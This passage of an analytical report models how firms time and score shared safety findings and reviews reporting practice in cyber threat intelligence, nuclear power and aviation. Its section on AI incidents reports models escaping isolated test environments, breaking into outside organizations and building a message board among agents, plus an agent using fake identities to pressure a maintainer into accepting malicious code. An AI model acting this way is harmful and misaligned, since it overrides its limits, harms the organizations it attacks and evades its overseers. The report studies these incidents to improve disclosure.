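V₀ is the finding's value to other members on the day of discovery, and t is the delay before they receive it. The decay rate λ (unrelated to the λ used earlier for expected findings) gives a half-life of 0.69/λ. If the half-life is three months, λ is about 0.23 per month, and a nine-month delay leaves 12.5% of the value.

Some findings lose their value almost at once, as Arbor's finding does when a hobbyist posts the table trick. The formula still gives the average value if the chance of such a post is the same every month.

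Now suppose Arbor's exclusive knowledge is worth a per month at first and fades at rate ρ. The credit it would get for sharing starts at R and fades at the same rate. If Arbor waits T months before sharing, its total gain is:

**(a/ρ)(1 − e^(−ρT)) + R·e^(−ρT)**

The part with a is what Arbor earns from its advantage while it waits, and the part with R is the credit it gets at the end. As T grows, the total moves steadily from R, the gain from sharing at once, toward a/ρ, the gain from never sharing. No date in between is better than both. Arbor should share immediately if R is at least a/ρ, which is the same as:

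**ρR ≥ a**

With a = 2 and a three-month half-life, R must be at least 8.7, which is more than four months' worth of the initial advantage.

If credit never fades, Arbor always does better by waiting, because it can use up its advantage and then collect all of R. An exchange creates this incentive whenever it gives a report the same credit no matter when it arrives.

Credit that fades too slowly leads to a limited delay. Let σ be the rate at which credit fades. If σ is below ρ and σR is below a, Arbor does best to share after:

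**T = ln(a/(σR)) / (ρ − σ)**

The table uses a = 2 and R = 10, with a three-month half-life for both Arbor's advantage and the finding's value to others.

| Half-life of the credit | When Arbor shares | Value left for the others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | At once | 100% |
| 6 months | After 4.8 months | 33% |
| 12 months | After 7.2 months | 19% |
| Credit never fades | Once its advantage is gone | Almost nothing |

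An exchange could match the two rates by crediting only the first member to report a finding. Arbor would then lose its chance at credit when a rival reported the same fault, which is roughly when it would lose its advantage. The exchange would not need to know when Arbor discovered the fault.

This works poorly for findings that nobody else is close to making, so the most original findings are the hardest to obtain on time. If Arbor's advantage had a half-life of two years, R would have to be about 69.

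### How quickly threat indicators go stale

*Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) defines timeliness as the time between the discovery of a threat and the publication of its indicators. It notes that defenses against phishing and spam depend on short delays. Attackers abandon addresses quickly, and an innocent business may take one over, so an old indicator can do harm as well as lose its value. Recipients have to decide when to discard indicators, which is the subject of *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (2023).

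Outsiders rarely know when a firm discovered a threat, but they can see when an indicator appears in different feeds. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared these times across public and commercial sources.

*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen et al., 2020) compared paid feeds from two vendors and found that few indicators appeared in both. Those that did reached the second vendor's feed an average of a month after the first's.

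If a firm's advantage lasts a month on average and has a constant chance of ending, ρ is 1 per month. Arbor would then need a credit of only 2 to share immediately, instead of 8.7. But the average leaves out the indicators that the other vendor never listed, and a firm that finds one of those keeps its advantage much longer.

*TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that searches social media in many languages for signs of attacks. Over 31 days, 1,126 of the indicators and software vulnerabilities it found also appeared in at least one of six public feeds, and the system detected 18.7% of them first. These included eight vulnerabilities that it found before CISA added them to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. A firm may therefore be withholding a finding that others are already discussing on social media.

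These figures show when indicators became available, so none of them is a half-life. A proper estimate of decay would also need the number of attacks each indicator could still have stopped on each later day.

### Slower decay at nuclear plants

A finding about a fault in a nuclear plant's backup generator may be useful to other plants for decades. If it lost half its value every ten years, it would keep 81% of that value after a three-year delay. Even so, the nuclear industry sets short deadlines for a first report because some events need an emergency response.

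In the United States, nuclear plant operators notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of certain events immediately and submit a written report later. The NRC training manual *Reportability* says event reporting is meant to aid emergency response and feed operating experience back into plants. For plants licensed under one part of the federal rules, eCFR's *Licensee event report system* sets the deadline for the written report at 60 days after discovery. In France, the guideline for most events classed as significant is two working days, according to ASN's *Annual report 2024*.

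These deadlines are for telling a regulator, and lessons take longer to reach other countries. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency run a reporting system for 35 countries and publish a digest of the lessons every few years. The latest edition cited here, *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020), draws on 246 reports.

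The first five digests came out one or two calendar years after the period they covered. The sixth took four years and the seventh took three, so a reader of the seventh might learn of an event from early 2015 five years later. Participating countries can read the individual reports in a database without waiting for the digest, so they presumably learn of events sooner.

Faster reporting would not solve everything. The NEA and IAEA found that some events resembled ones from earlier years, apparently because plants had not always acted effectively on past lessons. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an industry body, addresses this by expecting members to carry out the recommendations in its most important reports and having review teams evaluate whether they have done so effectively, according to its *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*.

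### AI incidents with known dates

In the summer of 2026, three organizations disclosed within two weeks that AI models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was the first to disclose that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three organizations because tests that should have been offline were connected to the internet.

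The third case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The most serious action in its *Incident Report* was an AI agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacks happened | July 11–13 | From April | July 25–28 |
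| When the organization found out | July 19 | July 24 | July 28 |
| When it told those affected | July 20 | July 27 | Some before August 4 |
| When it told the public | July 21 | July 30 | August 4 |
| Days from finding out to telling the public | 2 | 6 | 7 |

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered AISI's notice on the day it appeared. On October 23, AISI published a further analysis of why the model had behaved this way. Dating the disclosure from that analysis would give a lag of 87 days instead of seven.

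Anthropic's review shows how much timing can matter. Anthropic began it two days after OpenAI's announcement and had found all three incidents by the next day. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. Meta later disclosed a similar case, according to Scientific American.

These discoveries might have come sooner with an earlier warning. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission around May 26, eight weeks before the public announcement. If OpenAI had shared this at the time, Anthropic might have searched its records in late May.

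But OpenAI seems more likely to have missed the importance of what it had found than to have decided to withhold it. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know in early July about the message board the agents had built, or how much the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI also concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

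Public dates also don't show when rivals learned of an incident privately. OpenAI might have warned other developers before July 21, through the Frontier Model Forum or by telephone. Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that no private warning had prompted one earlier. The same may not be true of other companies.

The same caution applies to Google DeepMind. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that it had tightened its rules on publishing research. According to Slashdot's summary of the report, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s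 new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

If a finding's value halves every three months, a six-month embargo would leave a quarter of it. The embargo may not apply to safety findings, but some of the work that researchers said DeepMind had held back sounds relevant to safety. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models and work in which Google's models performed poorly.

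Google was also slow to publish safety information about a product already in use. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Three weeks later it published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and tested. The card was six pages long, according to Fortune (2025).

### An early notice and a full report

Companies have good reasons to delay a full report, including that early explanations are often wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of the model, because Claude had said it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that claim in a later assessment, after finding that Claude had tended to dismiss evidence that its targets were real and had pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic attributed the mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly.

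The hurried search had also missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. OpenAI's first account was incomplete too. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that more outside organizations and services were affected than OpenAI had first said.

Another good reason to delay sharing a finding is to give someone time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. OpenAI's models had been exploiting weaknesses in Artifactory, a program made by JFrog that stores software packages. On July 6, OpenAI privately told JFrog about one of these weaknesses. Starting on July 8, the models used a different one to reach the internet. By July 28, as Willison (2026) noted, JFrog had publicly confirmed that the escape involved Artifactory and had issued a release that listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

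Neither reason justifies complete silence. A firm can send a short notice of what others should check, then a full report once it has finished its analysis or the repair is ready. The useful part of Anthropic's first notice was the advice that other developers search their own test records, which was still sound after Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. A notice about Artifactory could have told other developers to cut such programs off from the internet without explaining how the models got through.

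Suppose a full report has a usable detail of 0.9 but takes two months to write. With a three-month half-life, 63% of the value remains, so the report delivers a value of 0.57. If the firm sends a notice with a usable detail of 0.5 immediately and the rest after two months, the total value rises to 0.75 (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.63). For a fast-moving attack with a half-life of one week, the full report alone would deliver almost nothing, while the notice would deliver 0.5.

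An early notice should separate what the firm observed from what it thinks caused it, so recipients know which parts may change. Firms may still worry that a mistaken notice will count against them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance research group, recommends trying out "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage candid, early reports. An exchange could adopt a simple version by promising never to penalize a firm for an honest error in a prompt notice.

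A firm could also abuse the arrangement by sending notices and never following up. The exchange could agree on a due date for the full report at the start and withhold part of the credit until it arrives. When Fortune (2026) wrote about the Hugging Face case in late July, OpenAI had promised more detail "in the coming weeks", but an exchange would want a specific date.

### When the clock starts

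Reporting lag is measured from discovery, but a firm may have several plausible discovery dates. Tom's Hardware counted from the weekend of the attack and found that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were responsible. By OpenAI's own dates, it notified Hugging Face one day after detecting suspicious activity. The choice of starting date affects the lag before the public announcement on July 21 even more.

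| Event that starts the clock | Date | Days until the public announcement |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees agents reaching the internet without permission | About May 26 | 56 |
| A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents scanning the research network | June 27 | 24 |
| Staff find that agents have taken control of Artifactory | July 5 | 16 |
| The attack on Hugging Face's production systems begins | July 11 | 10 |
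| OpenAI detects the activity that leads it to the attack | July 19 | 2 |

The May events were part of a separate run, and OpenAI has no evidence that they led directly to the Hugging Face attack. But knowing about them would have been useful to a developer that wanted to know whether agents could escape.

An exchange could ask for four dates with each report: when the failure happened, when the firm saw the first sign of it, when staff understood it, and when the firm submitted the report. A long gap between the first sign and understanding suggests weak monitoring or a hard problem, while a long delay before submission once staff understood the failure is better evidence of reluctance to share.

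Firms can misstate when they discovered a fault. Arbor discovered its fault on 1 March, so a report on 10 May has a lag of 70 days. If Arbor claimed it discovered the fault on 5 May, the lag would appear to be five days. But if it had visibly rebuilt its filter in March, the exchange would have reason to doubt the claim.

Measuring delay from the event is harder to manipulate, but somewhat unfair to firms that could not have known sooner. The US Department of Energy measured delay this way for workplace injuries at its sites. Its *CAIRS ORPS Quality Analysis* sorted cases from 2006 and 2007 into 15-day bands by the time between the injury and its entry in a database. The department expected most entries within 15 days and nearly all within about a month. It also recognized that some late entries were legitimate, for example when an injury only later became serious enough to record.

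The department used data from October 2008, almost ten months after the last injuries in the sample, which gave late entries time to arrive. An exchange that measured lag at the end of each year would miss that year's slowest reports and overestimate how quickly its members reported.

### Findings that never arrive

Suppose Arbor has ten findings in a year. It reports four, after 5, 10, 20 and 25 days, and withholds the other six. Birch also has ten findings and reports each one after 40 days. If the exchange looks only at submitted reports, Arbor's median lag is 15 days and Birch's is 40, so Arbor appears to be the better member. Measuring the share of all findings reported within 60 days reverses the ranking, with Arbor at 40% and Birch at 100%.

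Aviation has the same problem, but the delays can be measured because plane crashes are public. International guidance calls for a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident and a final report ideally within 12 months. AirInsight (2023) reports a count in which 31 final reports had appeared in less than a year and 58 had taken one to three years, so about a third of the reports that arrived within three years were on time.

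The delays look worse when missing reports are counted too. FlightGlobal describes an analysis of 242 accidents between 2018 and mid-2023, of which only 113 had a final report. If the accidents were spread evenly, about 44 happened in the last 12 months of the period, so many of their reports were not yet due. That still leaves about 85 overdue reports.

A safety exchange has no public list of accidents to check against, so it can calculate the lag of the reports it has but not the share of findings that are missing. If it judges members by their average lag, it gives them a reason to withhold their oldest findings, because submitting one would raise their average.

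Fading credit has a similar drawback, because a firm has no reason to report a finding once the credit for it falls below the cost of writing it up. An exchange could offer a small permanent credit for any useful report, however late. In the earlier model, a permanent credit of 1 would raise the initial credit needed for immediate sharing from 8.7 to 9.7, because a firm that waits would no longer lose all the credit.

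## Scoring the reports members submit

An exchange can reward useful reports only if it can tell them from useless ones. It can check a report against trusted answers, other members' reports, other people's judgments of it, or later events. All of these methods can expose padding, but they differ in how well they handle vague or late reports and in how easily members can game them.

### Checking reports against trusted answers

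*Beyond Free Riding* (Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a score called Quality of Indicators, meant to catch members that submit raw output from security software to raise their contribution count.

Their example of an indicator is a malware sample labeled with its family. An assessor, who could be any member with the necessary data, checks the label against a reference set of cases with trusted answers. Here, analysts have confirmed by hand which family each sample in the set belongs to.

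Most new samples will not be in the reference set, so the assessor trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The classifier describes each reference sample with a list of numbers, such as its file size and how often it changes system settings, and averages these numbers for each family. It then gives a new sample the label of the family whose average is nearest, with an adjustment for how common each family is.

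The assessor gives each member four scores.

| Score | How the assessor calculates it |
|---|---|
| Correctness (C) | Share of the member's labels that match the expected ones |
| Relevance (R) | Average weight of the threats reported, with higher weights for threats that members care about more |
| Utility (U) | Average weight of the labels, with higher weights for more informative ones |
| Uniqueness (N) | Share of the member's samples that no other member submitted |

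The overall quality is a weighted sum:

**quality = w₁C + w₂R + w₃U + w₄N**

The four weights add up to 1, and each exchange or member can choose its own.

The relevance formula needs correcting before use. Al-Ibrahim and colleagues call relevance an average, but the printed formula divides by the sum of the label weights instead of the number of samples. A member that sent twice as many samples of the same kinds would score twice as high, which again rewards volume.

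### A test on antivirus labels

Al-Ibrahim and colleagues tested the method on 12,187 malware samples from 11 families, collected between 2011 and 2013. VirusTotal, which runs many companies' antivirus scanners on uploaded files, supplied each vendor's label for the samples.

The relevance weights were 5 for malware aimed at particular organizations, 3 for Trojans such as Zeus, which steals banking passwords, 1 for programs that flood websites with traffic, and zero for other labels. The flooding programs made up 54% of the samples but had the lowest nonzero weight, on the grounds that the security community cares more about rarer and more sophisticated threats. The utility scores were 5 for a recognized family name, 2 for a generic label such as "trojan", and 1 for an uninformative label such as "suspicious".

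Three vendors labeled their samples correctly at rates from about 80% to the high 90s, but most vendors scored much lower on correctness than on volume. Several vendors with very high volume had overall quality scores close to zero, and Al-Ibrahim and colleagues called them potential free-riders. Others had high quality scores despite modest volume.

The vendors' identities are secret, so an invented example shows more clearly how the scores work. It leaves out uniqueness, weights the other three scores equally, and divides relevance and utility by 5 so they run from 0 to 1.

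| Vendor | Samples | Correctness | Relevance | Utility | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: names 50 flooding programs correctly, calls the rest "suspicious" | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| B: names 90 targeted programs correctly, calls the rest "trojan" | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| C: names one targeted program correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The method correctly ranks B above A, although A sent ten times as many samples. But it also ranks C above B, because an average doesn't reflect how much a member sends. A member could get a perfect score by submitting only its most certain finding. To prevent this, an exchange would have to total the value of a member's reports as well as average it.

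The test left out uniqueness, which Al-Ibrahim and colleagues considered trivial to assess. They also chose the weights themselves, and a different choice could change the ranking. A bank, for example, might reasonably give Zeus a 5. A sample with the wrong label gets zero for relevance, so a single mistake lowers both correctness and relevance, but a specific wrong family name still earns full marks for utility. Three vendors did well on utility while their correctness and relevance were insignificant.

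A low score is also poor evidence of free-riding. VirusTotal ran the scanners, so the vendors were not choosing what to tell one another. A scanner that labels a file only "suspicious" may still protect its customers. Vendors also often have their own names for the same family, so a sample of the Avzhan family might be labeled "Trojan.Win32.ServStart".

The reference set is hard to build even for malware. Al-Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work on Zeus that needed the combined labels of 18 vendors to get close to perfect correctness. *QOI*, a 2018 conference version by Park, Alasmary and colleagues, adds that members who rely on one assessor have to trust it completely, and that the system stops working if the assessor does. Both versions suggest using several assessors and combining their scores.

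The larger problem for safety findings is that a classifier can only choose among families it already knows. If a member correctly describes a new kind of fault, the classifier assigns it to the nearest known family and marks the member's label as wrong. The method is therefore best suited to exchanges that handle thousands of similar items, and it would penalize some of the most valuable reports in an exchange among AI developers.

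### What a member adds to the pool

An exchange can also estimate how much its members would lose without a particular contributor. The simplest measure is the exclusive share, the fraction of a member's findings that nobody else submitted. The remaining fraction, which others also submitted, is the overlap.

Suppose Arbor and Birch each send the same ten minor findings, and Cedar sends one severe finding. The exchange values each minor finding at 1 point and the severe one at 15, so the pool is worth 25 points.

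| | Arbor | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports counted | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Exclusive share | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Value lost if the member had sent nothing | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 15 |

A count makes Cedar look like the weakest member. The exclusive share corrects this but treats Arbor and Birch as if they had contributed nothing. The exchange would lose nothing if only one of them left, but 10 points if both did.

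The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this by imagining that the members join one at a time. Each gets credit for the value it adds on joining, averaged over every possible order:

**credit to member i = average of [v(S and i) − v(S)]**

S is the group that has already joined, and v is the value of everything the group has sent. Arbor adds 10 points in the half of the orders where it joins before Birch and nothing in the other half, so its average is 5. Cedar adds 15 points no matter when it joins. The credits add up to 25 points, the value of the pool.

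Ten members can join in about 3.6 million orders, but the exchange rarely needs to go through them. If the values of separate findings add up, the Shapley value splits each finding's points equally among the members that sent it, because each of them is equally likely to have joined first.

This shortcut fails when reports are worth more together than separately. If Arbor explains the cause of a fault and Birch supplies the remedy, the two reports might be worth 6 points together and nothing alone. Removing either member would lose the exchange all 6 points, so crediting each with the full loss would award 12 points in total. The Shapley value gives them 3 each.

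### Copying another member's findings

An equal split rewards copying. If Dogwood reads the ten minor findings and resubmits them, it gets 3.3 points, and Arbor and Birch fall from 5 points to 3.3 each. Alternatively, Arbor could enroll a subsidiary as a separate member and have it submit the same ten reports. Arbor's two accounts would then get 6.7 points in total, and Birch would get 3.3.

Crediting only the first sender removes both incentives and encourages members to report promptly. But if Birch found the faults independently and reported them a day after Arbor, it would get nothing, even though its report confirms that the faults are widespread. An exchange could reserve a small part of the credit for members that submitted their reports before Arbor's was released to them, since they could not have copied it from the exchange.

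Neither rule stops members from copying public feeds, but the exchange can fix this by treating the feeds as an extra member that always joins first. If four of the ten minor findings were already public, Arbor and Birch would share credit for the other six and get 3 points each.

Software must also recognize when two reports describe the same fault. If it compares only the wording, a member can make an old finding look exclusive by rewriting it. A false report is also exclusive, because nobody else would have sent it. The exchange therefore has to check that a finding is real before giving credit for exclusivity.

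The Shapley value divides the points among members, but somebody still has to decide how many points each finding is worth. If the exchange gave Cedar's severe finding 1 point like the others, Cedar would receive 1 of 11 points instead of 15 of 25. Senders would like every finding to count as severe, and there may be no reference answer to check their claims against.

### Scoring judgments when nobody knows the answer

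One solution, called peer prediction, is to have other members rate the findings and to score the raters by comparing their answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original version in 2005. It rewards a rater according to how well their answer predicts the answer of another rater who examined the same item (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*).

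Suppose Birch and Cedar both examine other members' findings and rate each one "severe" or "minor". The exchange knows from experience that when one of them considers a finding severe, there is a 70% chance that the other does too. When one considers it minor, there is a 20% chance that the other considers it severe. Each of them therefore considers 40% of findings severe.

If Birch answers "severe", the exchange predicts a 70% chance that Cedar will say the same. Birch's score is the natural logarithm of the probability the exchange assigned to Cedar's actual answer. Scores are always negative, and closer to zero is better. The table gives Birch's average score if Cedar is honest.

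| What Birch really thinks | Birch answers "severe" | Birch answers "minor" |
|---|---|---|
| The finding is severe | −0.61 | −1.19 |
| The finding is minor | −1.03 | −0.50 |

Birch scores best by reporting what it thinks in both cases. Over many findings, honest answers would average −0.54. If Birch skipped the examination and always answered "minor", it would average −0.78. The exchange can turn the scores into payments or access, but the difference of about 0.23 must be worth more to Birch than the effort of examining a finding. If that takes $500 of staff time, each point has to be worth just over $2,100.

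This version requires the exchange to know the 70% and 20% in advance, which Lu and colleagues describe as a major obstacle to using it. Honesty is also only one of its stable outcomes. If Birch and Cedar both always answer "minor", each scores −0.22 every time, which is better than they could do by working honestly.

Later methods learn the pattern of answers from several similar items. Lu and colleagues list a 2013 paper by Dasgupta and Ghosh among the early examples. Their rule subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

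**score = agreement on the same items − agreement on different items**

For the second part, the exchange compares Birch's rating of one finding with Cedar's rating of an unrelated one. If informed members agree on 80% of shared findings and 50% of unrelated ones, they score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Two raters would agree at about these rates if each were right 89% of the time and half of all findings were severe.

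A member that always answers "minor" matches Cedar equally often on shared and unrelated findings, so it scores zero. If every member always answers "minor", agreement is 100% in both cases and they all score zero, so the simplest kind of collusion is not rewarded.

But members can still coordinate on something easy to observe. Suppose half the reports are longer than two pages, and members answer "severe" only for those. They agree on every shared finding and on half of the unrelated ones, so they score 0.5, more than they would by rating honestly. Busy raters could even settle on this shortcut independently. Lu and colleagues mention a related result in which students grading one another's work can all do well by using a shortcut that takes little effort.

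Peer prediction also fails when only one member holds a finding. Suppose the exchange asks all ten members whether they know of a way past each other's filters, and only Arbor does. Arbor's honest "yes" would match no other member's answer, so Arbor would score better by saying "no". The method therefore discourages members from revealing findings that only they hold, which are the ones the exchange most needs.

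An exchange should compare members' ratings of a report only after distributing it. Once Birch and Cedar have both examined Arbor's finding, each has evidence about the same fault, and comparing their ratings can show whether they took the task seriously. The exchange can use that comparison to score Birch and Cedar, and their ratings to help score Arbor.

### Comparing written judgments

A rating of "severe" leaves out most of what an engineer would want to know about a finding. Lu and colleagues extended peer prediction to written reviews by using a language model to estimate how likely one review is, given another. A review scores well if it makes a second reviewer's text easier to predict.

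A superficial review could do this too, because two reviews of the same item share obvious terms. Lu and colleagues' second method therefore gives the language model a synopsis of the item beforehand, so a review gets no extra credit for repeating what the synopsis contains.

Suppose Cedar states in its assessment of Arbor's finding that retraining the filter on tables leaves the same weakness in lists. The probabilities below are invented.

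| What the language model has read | Chance it gives to Cedar's statement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000 |
| A one-line summary of Arbor's report | 1 in 100 |
| The summary and a careful assessment by Birch | 1 in 20 |

If the language model had not read the summary, an assessment that merely repeated it would raise Birch's log score by 2.3, and a careful one would raise it by 3.9. Once the model has read the summary, repeating it adds nothing, while the careful assessment still adds 1.6. Giving the model the summary first therefore removes the reward for superficial work without changing the careful assessment's 1.6 lead.

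Lu and colleagues tested the methods on reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and on Yelp customer reviews. Degrading the reviews in any of three ways significantly lowered the scores from their basic method. On the ICLR data, human reviews scored higher on average than reviews by GPT-4, which scored higher than reviews by the older GPT-3.5. Adding the synopsis increased the penalty for machine-written reviews.

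These results are for average scores, so they do not show that the method could reliably judge a single review. The proof that honest, careful reviewing is stable also requires the language model's predictions to be close to the true probabilities, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might write an assessment as informative as an engineer's. A high score would then no longer indicate human effort, but that may not matter to an exchange, which wants informative assessments whoever writes them.

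The method still needs at least two members to examine each finding, and they could agree on their wording in advance. Lu and colleagues have a language model rephrase and summarize each review before scoring. This removes similarities of style but would not remove statements that two reviewers had agreed to include.

### Can a language model judge a report on its own?

It would be simpler to give a language model the reports and ask which is more useful. The closest recent evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether AI models prefer the same AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers do.

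Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored several proposals from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments the researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

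The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Almost all the models' scores could be explained by luck. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The sample is small, so each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, while the model wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. Both might have judged differently with more time.

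Human judgment was also not very reliable. Before the discussions and filtering, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. If an exchange asks one expert to rate each report, the ratings could therefore depend heavily on which expert it asks. Discussion helped partly because some disagreements came from misreading the text.

A safety report is easier to judge than a proposal in one respect, because it describes something that has already happened. Software can check whether the report names the affected system and gives a failure rate. TASTE is more relevant to judging importance, such as whether Cedar's finding deserves 15 points or 1.

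Models do much better when they can test ideas than when they can only read about them. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate AI system wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts while using less than half as much computing time for its experiments. The uncertainty range is wide, but even its low end favors the model.

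The exchange could score a report more strictly by giving it to an AI agent with a copy of an affected system and checking whether the agent can reproduce the fault and confirm a repair. Arbor's full account of the table trick would pass within a few attempts, while its sentence about "certain structured inputs" would probably require a long search. The number of attempts would directly measure usable detail, so vague entries that satisfy a completeness check would not help a sender.

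The main difficulty is that few AI developers would let an exchange run tests on their unreleased models. The exchange could use a public model instead, or each recipient could run the test privately and report only the result. A failed test would not prove that the sender had withheld something, because the fault might exist only in the sender's system.

Before relying on any automated judge, an exchange should test it on past reports whose usefulness is known. Benchmarks for judging research ideas could serve as templates. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions and labeled with reviewers' soundness scores. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a benchmark from the research institute Ai2 for testing judges of novelty, and software for building new test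 sets.

A weak judge can still be useful over many reports if its errors are random. Suppose it picks the better of two reports 60% of the time. Over 100 independent comparisons between two members, the member with the better reports would win most of them about 97% of the time. But errors that always favor long or confident reports would not cancel out, and members would soon learn to write that way.

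### Asking recipients

Recipients know whether a report applied to their systems and whether they had already heard of the fault, which an outside judge cannot know. Each recipient's rating can therefore reflect relevance, novelty, detail and timing at once.

Rivals may rate a good report low, friendly members may trade high ratings, and members with no reason to rate a report may not bother. Lu and colleagues note that online ratings tend to rise over time until they no longer distinguish good from bad, while written comments are more stable.

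A report's score also depends on how the exchange combines ratings. Suppose seven of nine recipients give Arbor's report an honest 0.8 and two rivals give it zero. The average falls to 0.62, but the median, the middle rating, stays at 0.8, so the median protects senders from a few hostile ratings. But if Arbor reports a fault in speech recognition that is worth 0.9 to two members and nothing to the other seven, the median is zero. The total of 1.8 describes the report's worth to the exchange much better.

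The exchange could count only the ratings from members that run the affected kind of system, and take the median of those. It would have to identify those members before seeing their ratings, or rivals could get their own ratings counted by claiming that the report applied to them.

Specific questions are harder to answer carelessly than a request for a score. An exchange could ask each recipient whether it already knew about the fault, whether it could run a check from the report, and whether it changed anything as a result. A firm that answers "yes" to the last question admits that it had the fault, so the exchange would have to keep individual answers secret and publish only totals.

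Recipients cannot see what a sender has removed from a report, so a clear, well-written one may satisfy them all even if it omits the conditions under which the fault is most dangerous. Their ratings are more reliable after they have tried to use the report than on the day they read it.

### Waiting to see what happens

Later events can settle questions that judges disagree about. If a member reports a malicious address, other members' security software may later record an attack from it. If Arbor reports a way past its filter, other developers can test their own filters and count how many fail. The earlier proposal by Jollès and colleagues to record how often each ThreatFox indicator detects an attack takes this approach.

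An exchange can use such results to discourage exaggeration. It asks the sender for the probability p that the fault affects a typical member, and deducts a penalty for each member that runs the test:

**penalty = (p − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the member has the fault and 0 if it does not. Suppose Arbor believes the chance of a fault is 70%. If it reports 70%, its expected penalty is 0.21. If it claims 95% to make its finding look more important, its expected penalty rises to 0.27. Arbor's honest estimate gives it the lowest expected penalty, so it has no reason to exaggerate the fault or play it down.

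This removes the incentive to misstate how widespread a fault is, but a sender could avoid the penalty by reporting nothing. The credit for a useful report would need to outweigh the penalties an honest sender can expect.

Scoring by harm is less fair than scoring by tests, because a successful warning prevents the harm that would have proved its value. If Birch repairs its filter in March, the table trick does no harm when the hobbyist posts it in May, and Arbor's report seems unnecessary. The exchange should instead score the report by the repair it led to.

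Rare dangers cause a similar problem. If a fault has a 1% chance of causing an accident each year, there is a 90% chance that nothing will happen in ten years. A warning about it would look worthless for most of that time, even if the accident would be catastrophic.

The delay also weakens the incentive, because the people who decided to share a finding may have left the firm by the time it earns credit. An exchange could give part of the credit on submission, based on a quick review, and the rest after recipients have tested the report.

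### What each method catches

No score reveals a finding that a member never submitted. The methods differ in what they can detect in the reports that do arrive.

| Method | Trivial reports | Sanitized reports | Late reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of Indicators | Yes, for familiar kinds of finding | Partly, when labels are generic | No |
| Shapley value | Copies of items already in the pool | Only if the points reflect detail | Only if the first sender gets the credit |
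| Peer prediction | Indirectly, by making ratings more careful | Indirectly | No |
| A language model that reads reports | Duplicates, but importance is hard to judge | Missing details, but vague ones may pass | Only if it knows when the finding became public |
| An AI agent that tests reports | Only with a record of known faults | Yes, if it has a suitable system | No |
| Recipients' ratings | Yes | Partly, since recipients may not notice a gap | Yes, if recipients say what they already knew |
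| Later events | Yes, but slowly | Partly, when recipients cannot use the report | Yes, if the exchange compares dates |

Any method that adds up the value of a member's reports gives lurkers a score of zero. A method that only averages quality gives them no score, which could make them look better than a member that sent several mediocre reports.

Software can check every report for duplicates and empty fields, but testing a report properly may take an engineer several days. An exchange might therefore test only a random sample and impose a larger penalty when it finds padding.

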